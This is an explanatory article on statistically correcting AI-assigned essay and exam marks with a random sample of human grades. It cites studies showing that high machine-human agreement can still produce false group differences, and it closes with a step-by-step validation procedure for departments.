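Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, tested the correction on 25,996 American school essays that people had already marked, so they knew the true average human mark. GPT-4o mini marked all the essays for $4.51. Its marks were too high and had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks. The correction, using human marks for a random 30% of the essays, gave an average of 2.853, compared with 2.857 from all the human marks.

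The 7,798 human marks in the 30% sample gave 2.854 on their own, so the machine's marks were hardly needed for that estimate. The correction did improve precision, cutting the variance by 23%. On a second set of 5,294 essays, written by younger pupils in a trial of a literacy programme, it cut the variance of the estimated effect by only 11%.

When a machine is too generous mainly to the papers it marks highest, a random sample may contain too many or too few of those papers. Mozer and colleagues therefore sorted the essays into groups by machine mark, and by length in the larger set, and sampled the same share of each group. This reduced the variance by roughly another fifth, about as much as using the machine's marks had. Sampling more heavily where the machine is less reliable added little. In one of Kim's examples, where $R^2$ is 0.8 for half the papers and 0.3 for the rest, the best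 split needs 94 human grades, while sampling the same share of each half would need about 101.

### Why high agreement does not make raw marks safe

Many studies use marks to compare groups, such as students taught in two different ways. A bias in the marks cancels out of the comparison if it is the same in both groups, but otherwise it looks like a real difference between them. If a machine gives long essays higher marks than they deserve and one group writes longer essays, the bias will show up in a statistical test as an effect of the teaching.

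Arawjo simulated many such cases and found that high agreement with human graders did not protect against false positives. On five-point scales, tests on the raw machine marks gave the most false positives when quadratic weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually labelled "almost perfect". The rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no judgments, false positives fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but with a strong bias the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

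A machine whose marks agree more closely with human marks can be more likely to produce a false difference between groups, because there is less random noise to hide its bias. Suppose two groups of 500 students write equally good essays, with marks spread as in Lundgren's data, and a machine is a quarter of a grade more generous to one group. If its marks also contain enough noise to bring their correlation with the human marks within each group down to 0.70, a standard test will wrongly report a difference between the groups about 47% of the time. If there is much less noise and the correlation is 0.95, it will do so about 72% of the time. Agreement has to be nearly perfect to rule out a bias large enough to matter.

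Arawjo also shows a false finding in real data. He took 860 essays on four topics from ELLIPSE, the collection of essays by learners of English, and averaged the marks that six models gave each essay. He chose these topics because trained raters had given them almost the same average marks, from 3.06 to 3.15, with no significant difference ($p = 0.47$). On 30 essays per topic, the models and the raters reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.66, or "substantial agreement". But across all the essays, the raw machine marks differed significantly between topics ($p = 0.0002$), including between three of the six pairs. This was mainly because the models had over-marked one topic by 0.15 and under-marked another by 0.06.

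When Arawjo used the human grades to correct the machine's marks for each topic, the difference was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.31$). Arawjo then repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of human grades. The corrected analysis and an analysis of the human grades alone each produced a false finding in 3.7% of the samples. The correction did improve precision, making the 30 human grades per topic as informative as about 47 human grades used alone. Because Arawjo picked topics with nearly equal marks, the example shows that a careful validation can miss this problem, but not how often it happens.

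A machine's marks can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo invented a data set in which shorter, plainer writing improved the texts by 1.5 points, but the machine's preference for long texts almost exactly cancelled that gain. The machine's marks showed no difference between the versions, although their intraclass correlation with the human marks was 0.83. Correcting them with 15 human grades per version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points.

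### Individual students' marks

None of these methods makes an individual student's mark reliable. The correction estimates an average error, and adding it to everyone's mark leaves the students in the same order.

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's totals on twenty handwritten university exams correlated with the human totals at 0.97 and were 0.68 marks higher on average. Subtracting 0.68 from every total would fix the average. Even with this excellent agreement, though, the remaining differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 marks, judging by the reported test statistic, which is enough to matter to a student on a grade boundary.

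Other cases are much worse. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, a study of medical students who interviewed a simulated patient, the AI's average bias was 1.26 points and not statistically significant, but 95% of individual differences were expected to fall between −4.95 and 7.48 points. In the psychology study by Corsi and colleagues, even the best method put only 37% of the Manchester Metropolitan papers in the same degree class as the staff, and Claude's marks were still off by 6.7 points on average after correction for harshness.

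An AI's average mark can be close to the human average even when its individual marks mean very little. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, adding a mark scheme and five graded examples raised the AI's average for physics essays from 52.4 to 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3. The researchers warn that a model can achieve this just by learning what marks to expect.

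For marks that count, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) has the model propose a score and flag doubtful cases, while the instructor decides. How well this works depends on whether the flags catch the model's mistakes. In the psychology study, the models' own confidence ratings did not identify their mistakes, so a department would need another way to find them.

The corrected average also inherits the strictness or leniency of the people who marked the sample.

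### The order of the work

Arawjo and Mozer and colleagues both set out the steps for such a study. For a department that grades coursework, they come to roughly this:

1. **Tune the prompt on separate papers.** The department can't use a paper for the correction if it influenced the prompt, even if someone only glanced at a disagreement and changed a word.
2. **Freeze the prompt, the model version and the settings.** The machine then marks every paper in the study.
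3. **Draw the papers for human marking at random.** A comparison needs a random sample from each group. Papers that a lecturer happens to have marked already don't qualify, because the correction assumes that the machine's errors on the sample are typical of its errors on the rest.
4. **Grade blind.** The graders should not see the machine's marks or know which group a paper belongs to. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, uses the term "anchoring effect" for a shift in a person's judgment towards the AI's prediction. If graders moved halfway towards the machine's mark, the measured bias would be half its true size, and the correction would remove only half of it.
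5. **Check the squared correlation.** If it is below 0.2, the department can report the human grades alone, or improve the prompt and start again with new papers.
6. **Correct the result, however good the agreement looks, and report an interval.** Perfect agreement on the sample needs special care, because the formula then treats the machine as flawless. A fault that affects 5% of papers will be missing from a random sample of thirty about one time in five. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary papers per group, one marked slightly too high and one slightly too low. The report should also include the prompt, the model version, how the sample was drawn and how many human grades the result is worth.
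7. **Repeat the check when the model, the assignment or the markers change.** If only the model has changed, the department can have the new one mark the old papers and compare it with the human grades it already has. A new assignment needs new human grades.
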